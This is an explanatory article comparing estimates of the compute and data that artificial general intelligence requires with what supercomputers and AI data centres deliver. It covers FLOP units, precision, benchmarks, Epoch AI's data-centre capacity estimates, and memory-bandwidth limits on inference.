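# How much computation and data artificial general intelligence needs, and what supercomputers provide

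## The quantities being compared

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do nearly all the cognitive work that people can do. The idea that its arrival depends on computing power is old. Hans Moravec, I. J. Good and Ray Kurzweil all expected large breakthroughs once raw computing power neared certain thresholds. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, still treats computation as the main input to progress.

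Dividing the computation AGI needs by the computation the largest computers provide shows whether they already provide enough and, if not, by how much they fall short. The two figures must measure the same thing, but published figures for need and supply often measure different things. One may be a speed and the other an amount, or one may refer to building a system and the other to using it. Dividing mismatched figures can introduce a spurious factor of ten million, even when each figure is correct.

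### Rates and totals

The basic unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers that a computer stores in a kind of scientific notation. One convention, from a slide on Netlib, a repository of numerical software, counts an addition or multiplication as one operation, a division or square root as four, and a logarithm as eight. Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which makes their operations easy to count. Multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix takes about 2mnk FLOP, because each of the mn entries in the result needs k multiplications and nearly as many additions. Some authors count a multiplication and the addition after it as a single operation and write mnk instead. According to *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), this is the most common reason two papers differ by a factor of two.

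FLOP measures an amount of work. FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures how fast a machine does that work. The two relate as distance relates to speed:

total (FLOP) = rate (FLOP/s) × time (seconds)

A year has about 3.16 × 10^7 seconds, so a machine that sustains 10^18 FLOP/s, a little below the speed of today's fastest supercomputers, performs about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. It reaches 10^25 FLOP in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. Under the European Union's *AI Act*, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. This threshold applies to total computation regardless of speed, so a developer can reach it in weeks on a large cluster or in years on a small one.

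People write "FLOPs" for the plural of the amount and "FLOPS" for the rate, and dictionaries disagree about which one the word means. Specialists also confuse the two. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes thresholds in training compute, which is a total, as counts of "floating-point operations per second". A footnote by Epoch AI spells out FLOP in the same way while calling it a stock. The mistake doesn't affect anything else in either work.

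In one case, a whole argument depended on this ambiguity. The discussion under *Avoid the abbreviation FLOPs, use FLOP or FLOP/s instead*, a LessWrong forum post, quotes an online chat message about GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The message's writer reasoned that the human brain uses about 10^16 "flops", that training GPT-3 took about 10^23 "flops", and that GPT-3 had therefore used ten million times more than the brain. If so, computing power had long since stopped being the obstacle to AGI.

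The brain figure is a rate, with common estimates running from about 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. The GPT-3 figure is a total, more precisely about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Dividing a total by a rate gives a length of time, so "ten million" is a number of seconds, not brains. Treating it as a number of brains makes the answer depend on the unit of time. A brain that performs 10^16 FLOP each second performs 3.6 × 10^19 each hour and 3.2 × 10^23 each year. Dividing the writer's 10^23 by the hourly figure would make GPT-3 equal to 2,800 brains, while dividing it by the yearly figure would make it equal to a third of one.

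A brain computing at 10^16 FLOP/s would take about 116 days to perform 10^23 FLOP, and nearly a year to perform the more exact total for GPT-3. At the lower brain estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, the GPT-3 total would take nearly ten years.

### Training a system and running it

Current AI systems are neural networks. What a network can do depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and a large model has billions or trillions of them. During training, a computer repeatedly runs data through the network, measures the error in the output, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. A language model's data is divided into tokens, units of text that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. After training, the developer can copy the parameters and use the model. The computation needed to run the trained model is called inference.

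The two stages differ enormously in cost. To produce one token, an ordinary network uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes about 2 FLOP per parameter. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so a token costs about 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP. A processor that sustained 10^15 FLOP/s could in principle produce nearly 3,000 tokens a second, far faster than anyone reads. The same processor would need almost ten years to repeat GPT-3's training. (This counts arithmetic alone. On a single current chip the parameters would not even fit in memory.)

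AGI has at least two compute requirements, measured in different units. Training needs a total amount of computation, in FLOP, while running one copy at a useful pace needs a rate, in FLOP/s. A computer can meet one requirement and miss the other. Epoch AI compares training to research and development, a fixed cost that doesn't depend on how many copies follow, whereas each working copy needs its own inference compute. Running a million digital workers therefore takes a million times the rate needed for one, but no additional training.

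Developers can trade one kind of computation against the other within limits. A model that generates many candidate answers and keeps the best, or works through intermediate steps, can match a larger model that answers at once. Epoch AI writes this as

C = C_T × ι^(1/m)

where C_T is the training compute, ι is the factor by which inference grows, and C is the training compute that would give the same capability without the extra inference. The exponent m lies between about 1 and 2. At m = 2, a hundred times more inference is worth ten times more training. A single technique shifts at most one or two orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in this way, and combinations rarely shift more than a few, so a model far too small for a task will not manage it however long it runs. These figures rest on work from 2023, before developers began selling models trained to reason at length, and the limits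 may have moved since.

### Precision and achieved speed

A FLOP on one machine may not be equivalent to a FLOP on another, because the numbers can differ in precision. A standard 32-bit number has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the digits. Using fewer bits makes numbers less precise but lets a chip process more of them at once. Scientific simulation generally needs 64 bits, and the TOP500 list ranks supercomputers at that precision. "Exascale", properly used, means at least 10^18 FLOP/s at 64 bits. AI gets good results with 16, 8 or even 4 bits.

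The effect on a machine's apparent speed is large. Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* gives the published peak speeds of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that has become the standard of comparison for AI hardware. Analysts describe data centres in "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s that would match them.

| Number format | Published peak, trillion FLOP/s | Peak without sparsity, trillion FLOP/s |
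|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 60–67 | 60–67 |
| 16-bit | 1,979 | about 990 |
| 8-bit | 3,958 | about 1,980 |

The right-hand column is the relevant one for training. The published 16-bit and 8-bit figures assume sparsity, meaning at least two of every four values in a matrix are zero, so the chip can skip them. According to Construction Physics, training almost never meets this condition, and inference meets it only after an extra step called pruning.

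The measured speed of a whole supercomputer also depends on the precision of the arithmetic. In 2020 Japan's Fugaku reached 1.42 × 10^18 FLOP/s on a benchmark that permits 16-bit arithmetic, but 0.44 × 10^18 on the 64-bit test used for the TOP500 ranking. About a thousand H100s have a combined 16-bit peak of 10^18 FLOP/s, but that does not make them an exascale computer, because the term normally refers to 64-bit arithmetic.

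Peak speed is also an upper limit, which real workloads almost never sustain. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* calculates that an H100 with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s performs at most 3.56 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. The share of the peak that a workload achieves is its utilisation. At an illustrative utilisation of 40 percent, a machine with a peak of 10^18 FLOP/s performs 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year instead of 3.2 × 10^25. A single H100 in 16-bit training would run at about 400 trillion FLOP/s, a tenth of the highest figure in the table. Much of the loss arises because a processor also has to fetch and exchange numbers. *Transformative AI and Compute* therefore divides computation into logic, memory and interconnect, and a FLOP count covers only the logic.

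### Effective compute and data

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer FLOP each year. Researchers account for this with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference year. If a new method needs a fifth of the FLOP the old one did, a training run of 10^24 FLOP with the new method counts as 5 × 10^24 effective FLOP. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), an early use of the idea, estimated that effective training compute for the largest experiments grew by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018. Algorithms contributed a factor of 25, and more and faster hardware and longer runs contributed the other factor of 300,000.

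*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) stresses that effective compute is relative to a particular measure of performance and is harder to measure than raw training compute. For example, an algorithm could save a lot of computation in predicting text but much less in long-term planning. The gain can also vary with scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites experiments that compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16, so no single multiplier describes the improvement.

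Any figure for "the FLOP needed for AGI" must come with a date or a named set of algorithms before it can be compared with hardware. Epoch AI estimates, from uncertain evidence, that the computation needed for a fixed capability has been falling several-fold each year. At that pace, an undated estimate becomes too high by an order of magnitude within about two years.

A model's raw computation total can leave out other computation that the model depended on. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher". Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities using about 3 percent of the computation. DistilBERT's total looks small because it excludes the computation used to train the teacher it learned from.

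Data is a separate quantity, which language model developers count in tokens. Training compute rises with the number of parameters and tokens, so the same FLOP can train a large model on few tokens or a small one on many. A faster computer does not by itself supply more text. Epoch AI's model omits the availability and quality of data, which Epoch lists as a limitation. Some researchers think needing so much data is itself the problem. Joscha Bach, whom Musser interviewed in September 2026 for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, holds that a truly intelligent system should not need the entire Internet. If he is right, what is lacking is a better algorithm rather than more FLOP or tokens.

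### What counts as AGI

The requirement also depends on what the system must be able to do. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Mark Gubrud, who first used the term AGI in 1997, used it for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could take over wherever an operation needed human intelligence. His definition thus included a hardware comparison, which later definitions mostly omit, specifying only the work the system must do. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains, and on that scale GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent.

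Sarma and colleagues list more demanding definitions of AGI. One requires a system to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, which would let it automate almost all remote work. "Transformative AI" is defined by its effect, a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, which forecasters often take to mean economic growth accelerating tenfold.

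If one definition includes every task in another and adds more, its requirement cannot be lower. Epoch AI's model reflects this by assuming that the share of tasks AI can perform rises with effective compute. Transformative AI is harder to rank this way because it is defined by economic effect. A system that fell short of people at many tasks might still transform an economy if enough copies were running, while a fully human-level system with only a few copies might not. Such a definition could therefore lower the training total while raising the inference compute the world would need.

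Sarma and colleagues report a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the forecasts depended heavily on wording. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. This 69-year gap can't be read as a difference in required FLOP, because full automation also requires firms to adopt the technology, and the framing of a question alone can shift answers by ten to 15 years.

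In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president Greg Brockman said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. As Musser observes, AGI came several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. Under the looser definitions, existing computers are sufficient, because they trained and now run the systems that qualify. Computing power can be insufficient only under a definition that no existing system meets.

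## What supercomputers and AI data centres deliver

The largest computers are scientific supercomputers and AI data centres, two groups that hardly overlap. Operators of scientific supercomputers, mostly public laboratories, run a standard test and publish the result. Technology companies rarely run that test on their AI data centres, so outsiders have to estimate capacity from cooling equipment, building permits and whatever the owners disclose. By those estimates, the largest AI data centres have far more computing capacity than any scientific supercomputer, though the size of the gap depends on the precision of the arithmetic.

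### Linpack and the TOP500

The TOP500 project has ranked supercomputers since 1993 by their speed on High Performance Linpack (HPL). The program fills an n × n matrix A with random numbers and solves the equations Ax = b for n unknowns. The matrix is dense, meaning almost none of its entries are zero, so the machine can't save work by skipping zeros. The program splits A into a lower and an upper triangular matrix, then finds the unknowns one after another by substitution. The splitting takes about (2/3)n³ operations and nearly all the time. The score is the number of operations divided by the total time, and the rules require 64-bit precision.

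Operators choose n themselves and usually pick something close to the largest matrix that fits in memory. The arithmetic grows with n³ but the amount of stored data only with n², so a bigger problem gives the processors more work for each number they fetch. With n at 20 million, for example, the matrix takes up 3.2 petabytes and the solution about 5.3 × 10^21 FLOP, which would occupy today's fastest machine for 40 minutes. Few real programs reuse their data this heavily, which makes HPL a generous test. (On HPCG, a benchmark closer to ordinary scientific code, the same machine reaches a hundredth of its HPL speed.)

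Five machines are exascale. The top ten systems on the November 2026 list are the same as in June, according to TOP500 (2026). In the table, one exaFLOP/s is 10^18 FLOP/s, and the theoretical peak is the speed a machine would reach if every arithmetic unit were always busy.

| Machine | Country | HPL score, exaFLOP/s | Theoretical peak, exaFLOP/s | Power, megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | China | 2.198 | 2.736 | 42.2 |
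| El Capitan | United States | 1.809 | 2.821 | 29.7 |
| Frontier | United States | 1.353 | 2.056 | 24.6 |
| Aurora | United States | 1.012 | 1.980 | 38.7 |
| JUPITER Booster | Germany | 1.000 | 1.226 | 15.8 |

El Capitan has a higher peak speed than LineShine but a lower score, because it sustains 64 percent of its peak and LineShine sustains 80 percent. Aurora sustains 51 percent. Energy efficiency also varies widely. JUPITER Booster performs about 63 billion operations per joule of electricity, while Aurora, which runs at nearly the same speed, performs about 26 billion.

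Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reports that the 500 machines on the TOP500 list together sustain 19.57 exaFLOP/s. The top five account for 38 percent of that. Only 27 of the 500 were new in November, the fewest in the list's history, down from 45 a year earlier, according to The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025). Technical progress hasn't slowed, but according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026), the large cloud companies are buying so much memory and other hardware for AI that everyone else struggles to get it. TOP500's own commentary also describes a shift in growth toward "AI factories".

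Entry is also voluntary, so the ranking is a poor guide to the world's most powerful machines. In 2025 China's national laboratories and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois were still withholding results. Most AI companies don't take part either. The list therefore omits Colossus, the first large data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI, which originally had 100,000 H100 chips. *Colossus versus El Capitan* calculates that those chips had a combined 64-bit peak of about 6 exaFLOP/s, more than twice El Capitan's. Eagle, a Microsoft machine built from the same chips, is seventh on the list and sustains 66 percent of its peak. At that ratio Colossus would have scored about 4 exaFLOP/s, nearly double LineShine's result, although a cluster that size might well lose more performance than Eagle does in moving data between chips.

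### The same equations at lower precision

AI work doesn't need 64 bits, so HPL understates what these machines could do for it. A companion benchmark, HPL-MxP (for "mixed precision"), gives a closer estimate. The answer must still be accurate to 64 bits, but the machine may do most of the work with shorter numbers. The machine first splits the matrix into factors at low precision, typically 16 bits, and uses them to get a rough solution. It then calculates at 64 bits how far that solution misses b, uses the rough factors to solve for a correction, adds the correction, and repeats until the error is small enough. Each repeat takes on the order of n² operations, while the splitting takes on the order of n³, so the repeats add little to the total work.

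The score is the operation count of ordinary HPL divided by the new, shorter time. It therefore measures how much faster the machine gets to the same answer, rather than counting 16-bit operations.

In the results that accompany TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), El Capitan leads with 16.7 exaFLOP/s, 9.2 times its HPL score. Aurora reaches 11.6 exaFLOP/s (11.5 times its HPL score) and Frontier 11.4 (8.4 times). LineShine is fourth with 7.92, only 3.6 times its HPL score. JUPITER Booster's score must be between 3.3 and 7.92 exaFLOP/s. TOP500's *El Capitan Retains #1 as JUPITER Becomes Europe's First Exascale System* (2025) ranked it fourth in November 2025, ahead of a Japanese machine that scored 3.3, and LineShine has since overtaken it.

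LineShine gains so little because it consists entirely of general-purpose processors. The other four have accelerators, chips that also multiply matrices quickly at 64 bits but speed up far more with shorter numbers. A general-purpose unit of fixed width can process at most four 16-bit numbers in place of one 64-bit number, so a gain of 3.6 is about what one would expect. As a result, LineShine, the world's fastest supercomputer, has less than half of El Capitan's speed at the kind of arithmetic AI uses.

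Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer* describes HPL-MxP as approximating the mathematics of AI training. This is a fair description of the matrix multiplication. But training also requires loading data, updating parameters and synchronising thousands of chips, and a good HPL-MxP score doesn't guarantee that a machine will do those things well.

### Estimating the capacity of AI data centres

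The largest AI data centre known to Epoch AI is Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee. SpaceXAI, the AI arm of SpaceX, owns it and shares it with Anthropic and the coding tool Cursor. For most of November 2026, Epoch AI estimated its capacity at 1.112 million H100-equivalents, with 946 megawatts of IT power (the power available to servers, networking and storage, but not cooling). At the end of the month, Epoch AI raised the estimate to 1.475 million H100-equivalents and 1,246 megawatts. The five exascale supercomputers together draw 151 megawatts.

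Epoch calculates H100-equivalents by adding up the peak 8-bit speeds of all the AI chips at a site, without sparsity, and dividing by 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second, the corresponding figure for one H100. The result is based on the chips' rated speeds, not the speeds they achieve in use. It is easy to misread because the H100's published 16-bit speed, which assumes sparsity, is the same number. Epoch's total of 2.2 × 10^21 operations per second for Colossus 2, before the revision, is an 8-bit figure, and the 16-bit peak without sparsity is half of it.

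Colossus 2 is unusually well documented because SpaceX had to describe it in the filing for its stock-market listing. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) reports that the filing mentions a first cluster of about 110,000 Nvidia B200 chips, a second of 110,000 newer B300s, and an expansion of at least 220,000 more B300s. Each of these 440,000 chips is worth about 2.5 H100s at 8-bit precision, which gives the total of 1.112 million H100-equivalents. Musk said on 25 September that 550,000 chips were working at the site, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute*. At the same conversion rate, that is 1.39 million H100-equivalents, which falls between Epoch's earlier and later estimates and suggests that Epoch was right to raise its estimate.

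Most owners publish no such count, and Epoch has to work backwards from the heat. Almost all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, and modern AI data centres produce so much of it that the cooling equipment stands outside the buildings or on their roofs, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the steps:

1. Analysts identify the type of cooling unit in a high-resolution image, then count the units and their fans.
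2. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts fan number, fan diameter and floor space into cooling capacity.
3. Dividing that capacity by an overhead factor, for heat that doesn't come from IT equipment, gives the site's IT power.
4. Dividing IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network, gives the number of chips. Where the chip type is unknown, Epoch infers it from what the owner was buying about a quarter earlier.
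5. Multiplying the number of chips by the 8-bit speed of each gives the site's capacity.

Permits can be used to check estimates of a data centre's capacity. A data centre in the United States normally needs an air quality permit for its diesel backup generators, and the application lists their number and power. At a Google site in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, and the model used these to calculate 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit gave the flow of cooling water as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

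Going by product specifications, the true cooling capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts. Where Epoch had a reference value to compare with, its predictions were between 77 and 118 percent of that value. This range makes the method look somewhat more accurate than it is, since Epoch had tuned the model on those same reference values. A further analysis, probably the better guide, suggests that 80 percent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Misidentified equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which it recognised as unrealistic for a building of that size. The model can't handle the standard Amazon building, which has no visible fans.

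It is also hard to tell when a data centre starts computing, because a finished building may stand for months before its chips are working. Oracle, which owns the chips at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, implied in an April 2026 post that only 200 megawatts were running there. Epoch AI then moved its date for the site reaching 600 megawatts from the start of April to late May, according to its *Changelog* (2026). Owners' announcements are no more reliable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, which has Colossus as one of its two cases, found inconsistencies between what companies announced and the activity visible in satellite images.

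The 96 sites Epoch was tracking in November had a combined capacity of 15.8 million H100-equivalents, ITPro reports. Epoch estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. Those figures would put the world total at about 34 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 20 to 53 million. Most of the missing capacity is probably at smaller sites, since very large ones are hard to hide.

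### Which site comes second

Rankings for November 2026 differ on which sites are largest, although nearly all of them derive from Epoch AI. ITPro lists Colossus 2 and Abilene as the two largest. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, in first place, Colossus 2 in second and Abilene in third.

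The rankings disagree partly because some go by power and others by computing capacity. New Carlisle has more IT power than Abilene (1,037 megawatts against 824) but less computing capacity (818,000 H100-equivalents against 1.019 million). Amazon equips New Carlisle with its own Trainium chips, and the site gets about 790 H100-equivalents per megawatt, while Abilene uses Nvidia's newest chips and gets about 1,240. The rest of the disagreement comes from the revision at the end of November, which lifted Colossus 2 above New Carlisle in power as well. Since then Colossus 2 has led on both measures, with Abilene second by computing capacity and New Carlisle second by power.

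Abilene's second place assumes that all eight of its buildings are running. Oracle told investors on 10 September that it had delivered six of them, with 618 megawatts, but gave no date for the last two. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) counts those two as operational from 1 November because an earlier building took seven months to get from a similar stage of construction to operation. If they aren't yet running, the site has 764,000 H100-equivalents and drops to fifth, behind New Carlisle, Meta's Prometheus and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta. The order also changes often. By Epoch AI's estimates, New Carlisle, Fairwater Atlanta, Prometheus and Colossus 2 have each ranked first by computing capacity at some point since the middle of 2025. The order matters little for judging how much computation one site can supply, because the top five are all within a factor of two of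 each other.

### Ninety days of computation

Suppose a developer had all of Colossus 2 for 90 days, which is 7.8 million seconds. At roughly 10^15 dense 16-bit FLOP/s for each of 1.1 million H100-equivalents, the site peaks at about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP/s. With utilisation at 40 percent,

1.1 × 10^21 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 s ≈ 3.4 × 10^27 FLOP

The 40 percent is an assumption, not a measurement of this site. At that rate, Colossus 2 would pass the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in a little over six hours.

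Epoch's higher late-November estimate would raise the total to 4.5 × 10^27. Training at 8 bits, which Epoch believes most leading developers now do, could double that to about 9 × 10^27. A 1.4-fold error in the site's power would affect the total less than either the choice of precision or the guess at utilisation.

For El Capitan there are two measured speeds to choose from.

| Machine and basis | Speed used, FLOP/s | Total in 90 days, FLOP |
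|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, 16-bit, 40 percent of estimated peak | 4.4 × 10^20 | 3.4 × 10^27 |
| El Capitan, HPL-MxP score | 1.67 × 10^19 | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| El Capitan, 64-bit HPL score | 1.81 × 10^18 | 1.4 × 10^25 |

Colossus 2 is about 240 times as fast as El Capitan running at 64 bits (the HPL benchmark) and 26 times as fast as El Capitan running at mixed precision (HPL-MxP). El Capitan would need 60 years at its HPL speed, or six and a half at its HPL-MxP speed, to do the computation Colossus 2 does in 90 days.

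The factor of 240 comes mostly from comparing 16-bit operations with 64-bit ones, which need far more circuitry and energy. Colossus 2's lead would be much smaller if it had to run HPL, because three quarters of the chips in SpaceX's filing are B300s, which Nvidia designed with very little 64-bit capability.

The factor of 26 is more informative, but it still compares two different kinds of speed. El Capitan's operators measured its speed by timing the whole machine on one problem, so the result already includes the losses that the 40 percent is meant to represent for Colossus 2. Applying 40 percent to El Capitan as well would count those losses twice. However, the problem was a system of equations, and El Capitan might do noticeably worse at training a model.

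Most of that factor comes from size, since Colossus 2 has 32 times El Capitan's power supply. Per megawatt, El Capitan delivers about 0.56 exaFLOP/s on HPL-MxP, and Colossus 2, on the assumptions above, about 0.47. AI data centres typically draw only 60 to 80 percent of their capacity, which would put Colossus 2 slightly ahead. So the technology in a public supercomputer isn't notably worse for this purpose, but companies have bought much more hardware.

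The calculation also treats Colossus 2 as one computer. Epoch counts any group of buildings with a shared owner or operator as one data centre, as a rule of thumb if they are within ten kilometres of each other, whether or not a network joins them. Colossus 2 also has three users, and Epoch often can't tell how users divide a site. The site could therefore give 3.4 × 10^27 FLOP to a single training run only if SpaceXAI had exclusive use of it for three months and the network could support a run across the whole site.

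## Memory and data movement: what operation counts leave out

AI chips do arithmetic much faster than they can fetch the data it requires, so a program's speed often depends on memory and networks. Two machines with the same peak FLOP/s can therefore run the same program at very different speeds.

### The roofline rule

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that can pass between a processor and its memory. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves. The roofline rule combines them:

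achieved speed = min(peak FLOP/s, memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

On a graph of speed against intensity, this limit slopes upward and then goes flat at the peak, like the outline of a roof.

*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) gives the H100 chip's 8-bit peak as about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s and its memory bandwidth as 3.35 × 10^12 bytes per second. A program therefore has to perform about 600 operations per byte moved to reach the peak. Multiplying two n × n matrices of 8-bit numbers takes 2n³ operations and moves at least 3n² bytes, since the chip reads two matrices and writes one. That is at most 2n/3 operations per byte, so the chip can reach its peak only if n is about 900 or more. At n = 90, it reaches at most a tenth of the peak. A program that performs two operations per byte is limited to 6.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s, about a third of one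 percent of the peak.

Adding arithmetic units doesn't speed up a program limited by memory bandwidth. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) lists the specifications of two Nvidia racks, the GB200 and the newer GB300, each with 72 chips. Their peak 4-bit speeds are 720 and 1,080 petaFLOP/s (a petaFLOP/s is 10^15 FLOP/s), but both have a memory bandwidth of 576 terabytes per second. The GB300's peak speed is 50% higher, but it runs such a program no faster than the GB200 does. It does hold more data, 20.7 terabytes compared with 13.4.

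### HPCG

Unlike Linpack (HPL), the High-Performance Conjugate Gradient benchmark (HPCG) reuses very little of its data. It solves a sparse system of equations, in which nearly all the matrix entries are zero. Such systems are common in simulations of heat or airflow, where each point in space interacts only with its neighbours. The program starts from a guess and improves it step by step, and most of the work in each step is multiplying the matrix by a list of numbers. The processor uses each non-zero entry in one multiplication and one addition, then has to fetch the next. Each entry is a 64-bit number, which occupies eight bytes, so the intensity is at most a quarter of an operation per byte.

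The scores in TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) are accordingly tiny beside the same machines' HPL results.

| Machine | HPL rank | HPCG score, petaFLOP/s | HPCG as share of HPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 1 | 22.00 | 1.0% |
| El Capitan | 2 | 17.41 | 1.0% |
| Fugaku | 9 | 16.00 | 3.6% |
| Frontier | 3 | 14.05 | 1.0% |
| Aurora | 4 | 5.61 | 0.6% |

Fugaku, built in 2020, has unusually fast memory for its arithmetic speed. El Capitan is four times as fast as Fugaku on HPL but only 9 percent faster on HPCG. Aurora is more than twice as fast as Fugaku on HPL but only about a third as fast on HPCG, so which of the two is faster depends on the program.

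These scores are relevant to AI because one of the most common uses of a trained model has an arithmetic intensity nearly as low as HPCG's. They would be a poor guide if neural networks only multiplied large dense matrices.

### Writing one token at a time

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chip must read every weight (parameter) that the model uses. GPT-3's weights take up 175 gigabytes at one byte each. An H100 with enough memory to hold them would need 52 milliseconds to read them all, which would limit it to 19 tokens a second. Its arithmetic speed alone would allow nearly 3,000. The intensity is only two operations per byte read, so the arithmetic units are idle almost all the time.

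Serving many users at once raises the intensity to 2B operations per byte, because the chip reads each weight once and applies it to one token from each of B users. If weights were the only data the chip had to read, an H100 would reach its 8-bit peak at about 300 users. But it also has to read a separate KV cache for each user, which stores intermediate results for the text already processed so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new token.

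Epoch AI works through an example with Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on one GB200 rack. The model has a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token. At four bits per weight, a single user's token requires reading 16 gigabytes. Different tokens use different weights, however, and once there are more than about a hundred users the rack has to read practically the whole model, 500 gigabytes, at each step. Each user supplies 8,000 tokens of input and gets 1,000 back, and the cache adds about 280 megabytes per user per step. For B users' complete answers, in milliseconds:

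time to move data ≈ 869 + 0.5B

time to compute ≈ 1.5B

Two thirds of the computing time is spent on the input, which the model can process in parallel because all of it is available from the start. The rack can compute and move data at the same time, so whichever takes longer determines the overall speed.

| Users at once | Moving data, ms | Computing, ms | Tokens per second, all users | Tokens per second, each user |
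|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 919 | 150 | 109,000 | 1,088 |
| 869 | 1,304 | 1,304 | 667,000 | 767 |
| 2,000 | 1,869 | 3,000 | 667,000 | 333 |

Up to 869 users, bandwidth is the limit and each additional user adds little time. Beyond that, arithmetic is the limit, and more users only slow each other down. With 25,000 tokens of input, the crossover drops to 130 users. Epoch gives the arithmetic time for writing the answer for B users as 0.3B milliseconds in one place and 0.5B in another. The lower figure would move the 869-user crossover to about 1,090.

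Real racks are slower than the simple model predicts. Epoch fitted a fuller version to 111 benchmark runs, and in the best fit the chips reached 65 percent of their peak arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their peak bandwidth, with an added delay of 5 milliseconds per token. This lowered the estimate for one rack from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000. The low bandwidth figure also includes time the chips spend exchanging data with each other, which the model leaves out.

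### Why capacity for agents grew faster than FLOP/s

AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, depend even more on memory. An agent may have hundreds of thousands of tokens in its cache and add only a few at each step. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX InferenceXv3* explains that these caches fill the fast memory, so operators have to move some to slower storage and either send each conversation back to the machine that holds its cache or transfer the cache to another machine.

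In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity in 8-bit operations had grown 2.6-fold. A FLOP/s count would have understated the growth by a factor of 1.8. The technology site iXBT gives the details in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Epoch compared all the chips sold up to the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, and its 90 percent range for the growth is 4.2-fold to 5.1-fold. Its new Inference Performance Index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens in the cache and adds about 1,000. On this index, one GB300 chip equals eight H200s, a 2023 version of the H100 with more and faster memory. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the GB200 and GB300, supplied 73 percent of the world's agent capacity but 50 percent of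 its peak operations.

The index is calculated from specifications, and when Epoch tested it on a newer Kimi model, a GB300 delivered about half the predicted throughput. Much of the jump also came from a single change of chip generation. Epoch expects the next generation, Nvidia's Vera Rubin, to bring a gain of about 2.2 times per chip.

### Splitting a training run across chips

Training mostly avoids the one-token problem. The text already exists, so the chips can process millions of tokens together and use each weight many times per read. But a large run needs thousands of chips, which have to keep exchanging results. Developers can give copies of the model to different groups of chips, each with its own share of the data. They can also split individual matrices across chips, assign different layers to different chips, or, in models like Kimi K2.6, put the parts that handle different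 tokens on separate chips. Large runs combine these methods. Chips that hold copies of the same weights have to compute a shared adjustment after every step, and each chip receives about two numbers for every weight it holds.

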